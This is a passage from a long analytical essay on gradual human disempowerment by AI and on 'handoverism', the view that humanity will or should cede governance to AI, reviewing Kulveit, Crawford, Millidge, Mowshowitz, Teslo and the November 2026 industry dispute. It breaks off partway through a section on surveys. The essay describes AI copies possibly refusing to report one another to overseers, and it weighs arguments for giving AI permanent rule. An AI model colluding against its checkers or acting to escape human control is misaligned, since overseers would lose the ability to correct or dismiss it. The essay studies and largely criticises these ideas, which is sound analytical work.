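Kulveit and colleagues start from how people keep governments, markets and culture roughly in line with their interests. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also have influence without trying, because these systems all depend on human work and thought. A king who let his peasants starve had nobody to tax or send to war, and a factory owner whose staff all quit has nothing to sell. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that we overlook this protection because we have never lived without it.

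People would lose control of the economy if machines did the work better and more cheaply. They would no longer earn wages, so they couldn't strike and would have less to spend. A firm that kept its human staff on principle would lose business to firms that didn't.

Governments would need their citizens less too. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, compares this future with rentier states, which depend on oil revenue rather than their citizens' labour. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on jobs and services for citizens. But neither country lets its citizens choose who rules them, so both show how people can live comfortably without political power. Norway is a democracy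 with oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, thinks democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025.

Machines could come to produce most of the culture that people read and watch, and most of the ideas they believe. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* but finds one part of this argument convincing. Until now, groups have survived only if their beliefs kept them alive and productive. A religion that told its followers to stop farming would soon have died out, but it could last much longer if machines did the farming and wrote the sermons.

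When people lose control in one area, it becomes harder for them to regain it in others. Voters might demand protection for human jobs, but AI-run firms could spend their growing profits on lobbying against it. A government that no longer needed workers could watch them more closely, which would make it harder for them to organise.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could lose control of the economy even if AIs understood their instructions, obeyed them and never conspired with one another. In his view, this would happen if every owner told an AI to make as much money as possible and owners who interfered less made more.

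People might enjoy the early stages. Duvenaud expects the prices of most goods and services to fall, and imagines people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. He expects trouble when land or energy becomes scarce. Officials might then think it decadent for one family to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual beings. Shiller compared resources in the same way, but he relied on people's consent, which these officials might not seek.

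#### Objections to the mechanism

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Tyler Cowen calls the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He also points out that any one person would be nearly helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this hardly ever happens because people don't collude that well. He doubts that Chinese and American AIs would collude either, and expects "checks and balances forever", with plenty of human ownership.

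Mowshowitz answers that the argument does not require collusion, just as a shop can lose its customers to a cheaper rival and go out of business without any conspiracy. He grants that no single group has ever steered humanity. But he says that until recently people made nearly all the decisions that shaped events, and rulers who pushed them too far risked losing their cooperation. Checks and balances among AIs would prevent any one AI from taking over, but they would protect people only if some of the powerful AIs were acting on people's behalf.

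The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback in the paper's story only makes things worse, and that society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. But people react to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expected to become powerless might organise while employers still needed them. Jedlička thinks major social conflict could redirect or reverse the process.

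This is a good reason to doubt that people would become irrelevant without resisting, but resistance takes leverage, which people would be losing. A general strike could stop the economy when machines did a tenth of the work, but it would have no effect once they did all of it. Davidson thinks a gradual danger is easier to handle because people can respond as problems appear, but they may not recognise the problems in time if prices are falling and the apartments are getting nicer.

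### Crawford's board of directors

In January 2025 Crawford published an essay called "The future of humanity is in management" and used parts of it in his manifesto. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, the first part of the book's eighth chapter, he replies directly to Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks that as AI takes over each kind of work, people will move up a level.

In Crawford's account, people first become managers. A programmer leads a team of virtual programmers, and a writer edits the work of virtual journalists. When AI can lead the teams as well, people become chief executives. Most people today aren't suited to that job, but Crawford expects it to get much easier, because AI employees never quit, sulk or need persuading. They would also be cheap, so people could start companies for markets too small to support a human staff.

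When AI can do the chief executive's job too, people still own the companies and become "the board of directors for the economy and the world". They set the goals, explain them to the AIs and judge whether the AIs are achieving them.

Crawford insists the directors must really govern and not be "just along for the ride". He wants them to question their AI advisers, check facts for themselves, audit AIs that act alone, and replace those that perform badly. He also wants AIs to be able to report dangerous or unethical orders, including those from other AIs.

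Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run systems will become too fast and complicated for people to oversee. Crawford answers that AI can also help people understand these systems. Most people already need a lawyer to deal with the legal system, and AI could act as everyone's lawyer. AIs can also check one another's work. For example, one could test a program that another wrote, or several could debate a question before a panel of AI judges.

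Crawford recognizes that this works only if the checkers are different. If each checker misses 10 percent of dangerous plans, three checkers that make unrelated mistakes would all miss the same plan only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). But three copies of the same model might all miss the same 10 percent. Crawford adds that a copy might also refuse to report another copy, so he wants many kinds of AI model to remain in use.

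Crawford also concedes that none of this will happen automatically. He cites Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found that students using ChatGPT without guidance let it do their work and then score lower on exams, while those with good guidance can learn more than before. Crawford concludes that developers must design AI for people who want to learn and govern, and that otherwise "we may well be disempowered—gradually, or suddenly".

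He accepts that the danger is real but treats it mainly as a problem of design and effort. Kulveit and colleagues, however, think that firms and governments that made the effort would lose out to competitors.

### Whether owners can govern what they cannot follow

Company boards already have trouble governing their companies. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that investors have little control over the businesses they own, because managers know far more about each business and care more about it. A person who owns a small part of a thousand companies through a pension fund can hardly influence any of them. Millidge expects owners to have even less control when the managers are AIs that think faster than the owners and work in industries the owners have never seen.

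People can sometimes control what they don't understand. Patients can't follow what a surgeon does, but they can ask for a second opinion, compare survival rates and choose another hospital. Crawford's competing AI auditors would give owners similar checks. The owners would still have to know what they wanted and be able to tell when they weren't getting it. That is fairly easy when the goal is a cheaper washing machine, but harder when the goal is a good society in 50 years and every adviser is an AI.

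Speed may be a bigger problem than understanding. If one company's directors take a week to review a plan while a rival's AI approves its own plans in a second, the rival will usually reach the market first. Mowshowitz asks what human oversight is worth if the overseers know their judgment is worse than the AI's, don't understand what is happening, and expect their employers to replace them if they slow things down. Such people would probably approve whatever the AI proposed.

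This could begin well before AIs run companies alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine humans and AI. Some of those teams may produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values and still win because they are more efficient. To an outsider, those members would look just like Crawford's managers.

Careful review has some commercial value, since a company that lets an AI make a ruinous mistake also loses to its rivals. But as the AI improves, reviewers will catch fewer mistakes, and the delay will be harder to justify. A law could require every company to wait for review, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind rivals in their own country. Companies abroad would still have an advantage over them, so governments would have to agree on the rule.

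*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence, but treats the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. This gives a useful test of whether people are still in charge. Humanity might pass it for years without approving any individual decision, provided that it could dismiss the AIs and replace them. It would fail if the power stations and food supply depended on one system that nobody knew how to replace. Crawford's call for many different models is useful here too, since people can't dismiss an AI system they depend on if there is no alternative.

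### What would keep ownership secure

Crawford's directors have authority because they own the companies. Davidson offers the simplest reason to expect this to last. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. An owner can let AIs run the business unsupervised, stay competitive and keep the profits. Even if AIs did earn wages, developers could make so many copies that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running a computer.

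Millidge thinks history suggests that people would not stay in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures. The new wealth came from industries they didn't understand, and many industrialists began with one small loan and reinvested their profits.

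Millidge argues that the original owners' share must shrink if even 1 percent of the value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth. At that rate, a share of 100 percent takes 69 rounds to halve and about 458 to fall to 1 percent. If half leaks each round, which he thinks is closer to what happens today, the share falls below 1 percent after seven rounds.

But the aristocrats lost their position to other people, such as mill owners, so humanity's share of the economy stayed at 100 percent. It would fall only if AIs could keep money for themselves. Mowshowitz expects this because he thinks many people will choose to free their AIs, which will then compete on their own account. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build such AIs and thinks regulation could help prevent it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a human who owns an AI-run company has little reason to let the AI spend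 the company's money on its own projects. Whether humanity's share falls therefore depends partly on laws, which people still make.

#### Which people would own it

Even if humans kept all the wealth, most people might have very little. *Capital in the 22nd Century* estimates that capital now earns between 20 and 40 percent of income in developed countries, and wages make up most of the rest. Under full automation, capital's share would approach 100 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and about 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses don't contribute to building robots.

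Davidson therefore expects a few people to concentrate power in their hands, rather than everyone losing it. He doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies, with honest AI advisers to warn them, would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also warns that AI which replaces labour will entrench the power of those who already have it.

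If that happened, humans would still direct the economy, but nearly everyone would be excluded from the decisions. Crawford says that people will step up to ownership, but doesn't explain how those who own nothing will get a say. This outcome wouldn't count as the disempowerment of humanity, because some humans would still be in charge, but everyone else would find it hard to tell the difference.

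#### Whether the state would still share the money

Governments could tax the owners of capital and pay everyone an income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that this would be easier than today in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep a large share of their earnings to motivate them to work hard. But owners could move their investments abroad more easily, because a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. A country that refused to tax capital might attract so much investment that other countries could no longer pressure it.

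People's income would then depend on governments that no longer needed them. *How to Count AIs* argues that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts that voting would help much. He expects politicians to promise to protect human jobs and then find that competition with other countries prevents them from doing so. He also thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing to do but protest, governments would restrict protest and would no longer need those people to be free to go to work.

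*Capital in the 22nd Century* is more hopeful about democracy. It suggests that people can have power because of what they could destroy, as well as what they produce, and that society could find ways to keep such power widely shared. It compares this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit. But people can join a gym without the government's permission, and a state with robot police might not let its citizens keep the means to threaten it.

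Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small income forever. He compares them to a "useless head of state" in a machine economy they don't understand, and he worries that nobody would have a strong reason to keep paying them.

### Slightly richer and nearly powerless

Crawford describes an economy without human labour by means of a simple model:

Y = AK

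Y is output, K is capital (including robots and computers), and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate sA − δ.

Suppose A is 0.5, s is 0.3 and δ is 0.05. In a year, 100 machines then produce output worth 50 machines. The economy invests 15 machines' worth of that output in new machines, while five old ones wear out, so it starts the next year with 110. Output therefore grows by 10 percent a year without any human labor.

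Crawford presents this kind of growth as a route to "wealth beyond our wildest dreams". The equation, however, contains no people, so it can't tell us who gets the wealth. Suppose that people begin with all the income and that their share falls steadily to 1 percent over 50 years:

| | Start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 10.8 | 117 |
| People's share of income | 100% | 10% | 1% |
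| People's income | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |

People end up about 17 percent richer than they began. Their share of income shrinks by about 8.8 percent a year, but the economy grows slightly faster than that, so their income rises by about 0.3 percent every year. They never face a crash that might lead them to protest. But by the end, others receive 99 times as much as all of humanity. If money buys lobbyists, media and machines for the police, people have very little say over anything.

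Population growth or higher prices could also erase the small gain. If the population grew by 0.5 percent a year, income per person would end about 8 percent below where it started. If bidding by AI-run firms doubled the cost of food and housing, a family that spends a third of its income on them would need 33 percent more money, but it would have only 17 percent more.

The fall to 1 percent is an assumption, and a modest tax would change the result. Suppose people lose 9 percent of their share each year, but a tax gives them 3 percent of the rest. Their share then settles at 25 percent, where they lose 2.25 points a year and get 2.25 back. If the tax didn't slow growth, people would be about 29 times as rich after 50 years, instead of 1.17 times as rich. So a forecast of poverty or plenty may depend on whether the forecaster thinks governments would keep collecting the tax for people they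 no longer needed.

### Why humanists can differ in alarm

Crawford and Duvenaud want much the same thing. Crawford thinks a world where machines pamper people and decide everything for them would be a dystopia. Duvenaud wants to make sure that "something like existing humans get to decide" what happens to the rest of the universe. But Crawford looks forward to a golden age, while Duvenaud thinks there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, either gradually or in a faster takeover.

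Crawford and Duvenaud could share the same values and still have such different outlooks. Crawford thinks that AI can make a complicated world understandable, that AIs can keep one another honest, and that people can go on governing if they make the effort. Duvenaud thinks that competition will wear down the people who make that effort.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* agreed that humans might receive a shrinking share of wealth and influence, but didn't think this was necessarily bad if it happened peacefully. The commenter's reason was the familiar comparison of AIs to children. Evidence that people were losing control would therefore alarm Crawford but not the commenter.

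## Handing power to a benevolent AI by choice

People could also give up control on purpose. A humanist can easily object to AI-run firms pricing people out of food and land, but would find it much harder to say what is wrong with a world where everyone lives a long, healthy and interesting life and an AI governs because people asked it to.

In late 2026 this idea acquired the name "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, defines it as the view that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. This definition covers both a forecast and a recommendation. Someone who expects a handover may dread it, so it can be hard to tell what a person who talks about handover wants.

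### The case for handover

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will come to make better decisions than people do, eventually including decisions about government.
2. When people decide badly, other people suffer and die.
3. It is wrong to let them suffer and die so that we can stay in charge.
4. So people should hand decisions to AI once it makes them better.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, says that supporters of handing power to AI use self-driving cars as an example. Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 40,000 people a year and that machines would kill 4,000. Insisting that people keep driving would then mean accepting 36,000 extra deaths a year. Supporters also expect AI to become better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, and think that refusing to hand over control will then be irrational or even unethical.

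The argument is convincing for cars, but a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and much of government consists of choosing goals. A country has to decide how many immigrants to admit, and how much to spend on the old rather than the young. Engineers can count crashes and show that the machine has fewer because everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but nobody can count mistakes in immigration policy, because people disagree about which policies are mistakes.

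There would also be much less evidence. Cars make millions of trips, and engineers can learn from the crashes, but humanity has only one world to hand over. Smaller trials might help. A city could let an AI set its budget for five years and compare the results with its neighbours'. But the national government could still overrule that AI, and the AI might behave differently once nobody could overrule it.

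The comparison with cars also overstates what people lose by staying in charge. Suppose a town has 100 avoidable deaths a year. AI doctors, engineers and advisers working under human direction might prevent 90 of them, and an AI government 95. Keeping humans in charge would then mean five more deaths a year, not 95, because AI could prevent the other 90 without governing.

Five deaths are still a serious loss, and the people who die may not be the ones who cared about self-government. Humanists have no easy answer to this, because voters who refuse a better government also risk the lives of their neighbours and their neighbours' children, while a patient who refuses an operation risks only his own.

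Supporters have several kinds of AI rule in mind. Parekh names five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who modernised Turkey under one-party rule. "Night Watchman" refers to the night-watchman state, which does little except protect people from violence and theft, so such an AI would presumably leave people to settle most questions themselves.

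Scott Alexander describes the version called "God" in an essay defending handover, and Teslo thinks it is the one he prefers. He imagines that we have built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it is fully aligned, meaning it wants what is good for us. He would then let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and asks why we shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

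### Teslo's *Handing over humanity*

Ruxandra Teslo's essay of 11 November 2026 introduced many people outside the AI industry to the idea. Parekh calls it the best primer on handoverism, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word to a larger audience five days later. Teslo is a scientist and writer who has argued for faster and cheaper clinical trials, a common cause among progress writers, so her alarm doesn't come from a general dislike of technology.

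Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when a laboratory employee casually told her that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by AI. He added that it was still much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die". Teslo soon learned that his way of thinking was not unusual. People around her constantly discussed the probability of human extinction, which many put at 10 percent or higher, and some thought that AI systems might begin to improve themselves within months. Many people with these expectations regard a benevolent AI ruler as one of the better outcomes.

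Teslo does not think their closeness to the technology makes them good at predicting its effect on society, but she is sure they believe what they say and aren't inventing it to sell products. She complains that outsiders, including some very intelligent ones, have dismissed these ideas too quickly, without arguing against them.

Connor Williams reports her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the AI companies. Her estimate deserves some caution because she is a newcomer, and the number depends on what "supports" means. The laboratory employee counts as a supporter if the word includes people who see no other way to survive, but not if it covers only people who would choose an AI ruler over a safe world governed by humans. Williams considers handoverism mainstream among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do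 the most good and have considerable influence at Anthropic.

Teslo accepts that people might live comfortably after a handover, but objects that they would be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She struggles to see what democracy would mean there. She also has not heard a good answer to how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work, and she thinks even people's relationships with each other are in doubt.

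Some of this argument concerns well-being as well as power. A retired teacher may miss having pupils who need her, even if she doesn't miss voting on the school budget. So even a humanist who gives no weight to self-government could find that life under a kind AI lacked something. An AI ruler might be able to fix this, for example by leaving teaching to people, but it could restore self-government only by giving up some of its power.

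Teslo also told The New York Times, in remarks reproduced in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that for the first time the stated goal of technology is to reduce human agency. Older inventions took some decisions away from people too. A thermostat controls when the boiler runs, but somebody in the house still sets the temperature. In Alexander's version of handover, the AI would set the temperature as well.

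### Handover as the least bad option

The laboratory employee's reasoning can hold even if he dislikes AI rule. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies if people try to stay in charge of superintelligent AI, and a 5 percent chance if they hand over power. Suppose also that a future in which people govern themselves is worth 1, and a future under a kind AI is worth v. Trying to stay in charge then has an expected value of 0.8, and a handover has an expected value of 0.95v, so the handover is better if v is more than about 0.84. A humanist who thought that losing self-government would destroy a tenth of what makes life good would set v at 0.9, and so should choose the handover despite regretting the loss.

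But the answer changes if people could instead postpone superintelligence, also at a 5 percent risk of extinction. Leaving aside other downsides of delay, postponing would be worth 0.95, which is better than a handover for any v below 1. The employee ruled this out when he said that nobody could stop superintelligence. His conclusion rests mostly on that forecast, and a humanist could share all his values but reject the forecast.

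Mowshowitz finds handover unwelcome, but the only less doomed alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted, but have nothing better to offer and hope that people and wiser AIs will figure something out later.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has tried to describe an alternative. He wants people to stay in control through monitoring, and well-behaved AIs to stay far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to keep them from endangering the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak also expects people to lose control quickly on the present path.

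An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" applies the argument about competition to the companies that build AI, to suggest why they find it hard to turn back. He writes that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that for decades the organisations that bet on machines have been the ones that prospered. Whatever these organisations set out to do, he argues, they end up giving more of themselves to a future built on machines.

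Teslo told The New York Times that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If an outside force could stop them, the outcome is not inevitable. They are describing a coordination problem, in which each company would stop if the others did, and governments sometimes solve such problems. It is also odd to ask the public to consent to a handover on the grounds that the only alternative is death, when the companies developing the technology helped create that choice.

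### The dispute of November 2026

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, attacked the sense of inevitability in a lecture at Harvard in October. OpenAI published an adapted version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on its website on 18 November, noting that the views were his own. The "silent consensus" is the industry's belief that machines will replace people as the driving force of society and run companies and governments because they will be better at it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they think it is inevitable rather than good.

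Ball said that he despised the silent consensus, and argued that its believers have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. This is a fair point about speed, but AI could still displace people slowly. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, people may have to abandon many of liberalism's basic principles. He hopes that each person will instead use AI to become "a man expanded", more capable but still human.

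In a report Axios published on 25 November, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills attributed this to sources familiar with discussions inside the company. The claim is therefore second-hand, and the report doesn't name the employees. "Some employees" could mean a dozen or several hundred.

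Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus was extremely common in AI safety circles, and that some people there think it is good. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often called for human control, and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

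Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he said that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to human scientists. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

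Amodei answered within hours. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared government by AI with autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks the latter is often desirable and will save many lives. Axios stood by its report.

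#### Whether governing differs from doing tasks

Amodei's distinction explains most of the remarks Mills collected. An AI that designs a cancer drug does not decide whether the health service will pay for it. An AI that heads a laboratory gives people orders, but only at work, much as an employer does. The economy in *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to explain, because its AIs would decide who gets what, which is a large part of what governments do. Amodei offered it only as a possibility, and said that the AIs' judgments could derive from human values.

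People can also hand over government one task at a time. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI forecast tax receipts, then draft the budget, and then negotiate the details with other ministries' AIs. The minister still signs the budget, but after a few years may not know how to change it. No single step looks like a handover of power, but the result is much the same as the unplanned loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Amodei seems aware of this problem in AI development, where he thinks companies may need to slow or stop using AI to build more powerful AI when people can't supervise it properly.

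Williams does not believe the disavowal. He thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, disagrees about Amodei and finds his denial consistent with his earlier public statements. The most damaging evidence against the denial is a 2023 slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's hoped-for future as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the company fully approved the slide and does not attribute its words to Amodei. The public record better supports the view that Amodei has left a good deal open than the view that he secretly favours AI rule, though his denial is not evidence of what his employees believe.

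#### What the companies had to gain

Nearly everyone quoted by name had a commercial interest. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, which had gone public only a week earlier and whose shares fell below their starting price on the day of the dispute. Mowshowitz thinks the phrase "top AI executives" in the Axios report is largely code for a message that OpenAI often spreads. Some AI leaders also told Axios privately that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding a public backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, had just said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

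Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he complains that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He also had a commercial motive, since few investors would like his company to be known for wanting to put an AI in charge of the world. But his complaint suggests a useful test. A company that meant what it said about human control would at some point refuse to sell a profitable product because customers would lose control by using it.

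### Whether good government makes up for lost self-government

Amodei's comparison with autocracy raises the philosophical question better than the quarrel around it did. People have often had to choose between being governed well by others and governing themselves less well. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, said he would rather see his country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. Most people now think Filipinos were entitled to independence, and many would say this is because foreign rulers look after their own interests and a nation learns to govern itself by doing it. Neither reason applies to an AI that is truly benevolent and always governs better, so anyone who would still side with Quezon must value self-government for its own sake.

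Ball seems to give people's autonomy absolute priority. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which he wrote three months before the dispute, he says that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth is worth the loss of people's long-run autonomy. Taken literally, this puts autonomy above any number of lives, since medical discoveries save lives. Elsewhere in the essay he says, more moderately, that people should keep their autonomy even if this "sometimes trades off with both security and economic growth". The moderate version is easier to defend, but it leaves open how many deaths would be acceptable to preserve people's vote.

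Self-government is valuable partly because the worth of some results depends on who produced them. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the fastest computer-assisted run through the game Pokémon Blue. The friend had never attempted such a run, but had a new world record within a couple of days, without the practice that makes a record something to be proud of. Similarly, a town that argues for ten years and builds a mediocre bridge has achieved something it would not have achieved by receiving a perfect one. But if someone drowns on the ferry during those ten years, that achievement won't console their family.

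Zhou mainly objects that a fully aligned ruler is impossible. He thinks every person and every society contains many conflicting wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. In his view, any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Zhou, who was expecting a daughter when he wrote this, says that he does not consent.

Human governments also rule over people who disagree with them, but those who lose an election can campaign and may win the next one, which gives them a reason to accept the result. An AI could try to imitate this by compromising or by letting each side have its way in turn. It would still decide how long each side had to wait, and nobody could vote it out if it decided badly.

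A supporter of handover can reply that if governing ourselves is an important part of a good life, a wise and benevolent AI will know that and let us do it. It might keep only the power to prevent wars and plagues. Zhou himself half hopes that an AI given such power would remember what people wrote and hand the power back. But people would then govern themselves only because the AI allowed it, like a colony whose parliament meets with the governor's permission. They would have nearly all the benefits of self-government, but no security against the AI changing its mind.

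The cases below show where the two standards part. The table counts health, comfort and happiness as well-being, and leaves self-government out of it.

| Arrangement | Well-being | Collective agency |
|---|---|---|
| AI drives the cars, and people make the traffic laws | Higher, because fewer people die | Unchanged |
| An AI runs the hospitals, and parliament can dismiss it | Higher | Slightly lower, as long as parliament really can |
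| People govern with AI advice and sometimes ignore it | High, with avoidable mistakes | Kept |
| An AI governs well and permanently | Highest | Lost |

The standards rank the last two arrangements in opposite orders but hardly conflict over the cars and the hospitals, so a person can be enthusiastic about giving AI many jobs and still refuse to let it rule.

### Power that people can take back

People delegate power all the time. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and many have made those banks independent, but parliaments can take that power back by changing the law. It matters a great deal whether people could also take back power they had handed to an AI.

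Suppose an AI government has a 1 percent chance each year of turning bad. If people can always replace it within five years, they will spend, on average, fewer than five years per century under bad rule. If they can never replace it, the first failure is permanent, and they can expect to spend about 37 of the first 100 years under bad rule, and most of every later century. In this example, the power to dismiss the AI reduces the time under bad rule far more than a small improvement in its character would.

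Giving an AI power that people can take back differs in kind from giving it power permanently, even if the AI never turns bad. A shopkeeper who leaves everything to an excellent manager still owns the shop. She may not have given an order in years, but she could, and the manager knows it. Similarly, people who could dismiss their AI government but chose to keep it would still be governing themselves in a minimal way. Once they couldn't dismiss it, their approval would no longer affect whether it stayed in power.

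The difficulty is keeping a real power to dismiss the AI. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people can take decisions back only if they have kept the skill to make them. This skill is harder to keep when the AIs perform well, because nothing reveals its loss and training people to do the same job looks like a waste of time and money. After 40 years of good AI government, hardly anyone of working age would have run a ministry.

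Airline pilots deal with a small version of this problem by practising in simulators what the autopilot usually does. A country could go further and let human ministers govern one province without AI for a few years at a time. The province would probably be governed worse, and its residents might reasonably object to being the ones who suffer for it.

People would also need to know when to use their power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Voters who didn't understand finance, politics or science could still dismiss an AI after an obvious disaster, but they would find it much harder to notice a slow decline, especially if they got their news from the same AI.

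Finally, a legal right to dismiss the AI would mean little if the AI controlled the police and the power stations. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for protections that exist only on paper, and warns that people can lose their power while still voting. An AI doing the tasks Amodei describes would be easier to dismiss. A hospital that is unhappy with its AI can switch to a competitor's, if there are still competitors and some doctors remember how the hospital works.

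### People not yet born

Even if every adult alive voted for a permanent AI government, most of the people who lived under it would never have had a vote on it. In a 1789 letter to Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind another. He used life expectancy tables to calculate that most adults who had agreed to a law would be dead after about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire by then.

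Hardly any country has followed him, and people live contentedly under constitutions their great-grandparents wrote, but they can amend them. A permanent handover would be more like the contract John Stuart Mill considered in *On Liberty*, in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill thought that we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, and that this gives us no reason to uphold a choice to give up freedom for good. A kind AI is not a slave-owner, but the man who signed Mill's contract bound only himself, whereas a generation that accepted permanent AI rule would also bind its descendants.

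A supporter can answer that refusing a handover also affects people who have no say. A child who dies in 2080 because of a human government's mistake didn't choose to be governed by humans. This is true, but if we keep control, the people of 2080 can still hand it over, and they will know much more about AI than we do. They can't take control back if we give it up permanently. A supporter must therefore show that the lives lost by waiting outweigh the value of leaving later generations the choice, and the argument from self-driving cars doesn't show this.

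A time limit might be a reasonable compromise. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that new arrangements for governing the world be explicitly temporary. An AI government could, for example, have a charter that expired after 20 years unless people voted to renew it. Supporters of AI rule would then have to argue for continuing it, rather than opponents having to campaign to end it. The limit would work only if the AI gave up power when the charter expired.

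Another proposal shows how hard it would be to give informed consent. In its newsletter, Forethought argues that if people do hand over to AIs, they should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. It worries that AIs might otherwise fix the moral beliefs of the 21st century in place. This worry is reasonable, because if people in 1700 had handed power to an AI that shared their values for ever, it might still be protecting the slave trade.

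But people who handed power to an AI that revised its values would not know what they were agreeing to. The AI might conclude that animals should have votes, or that Shiller was right and people should have fewer children until there were none. It might even have good arguments, and if people could take power back, they could hear them and decide whether they were convinced.

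## What surveys and experiments show about attitudes to replacement

Arguments about succession often depend on claims about what people want, and surveys can test some of those claims. Psychologists and pollsters have asked thousands of people about human extinction, conscious machines and superintelligence, but rarely about a world in which something valuable replaces humanity. Most of their evidence is therefore only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis.

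### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst:

1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population.
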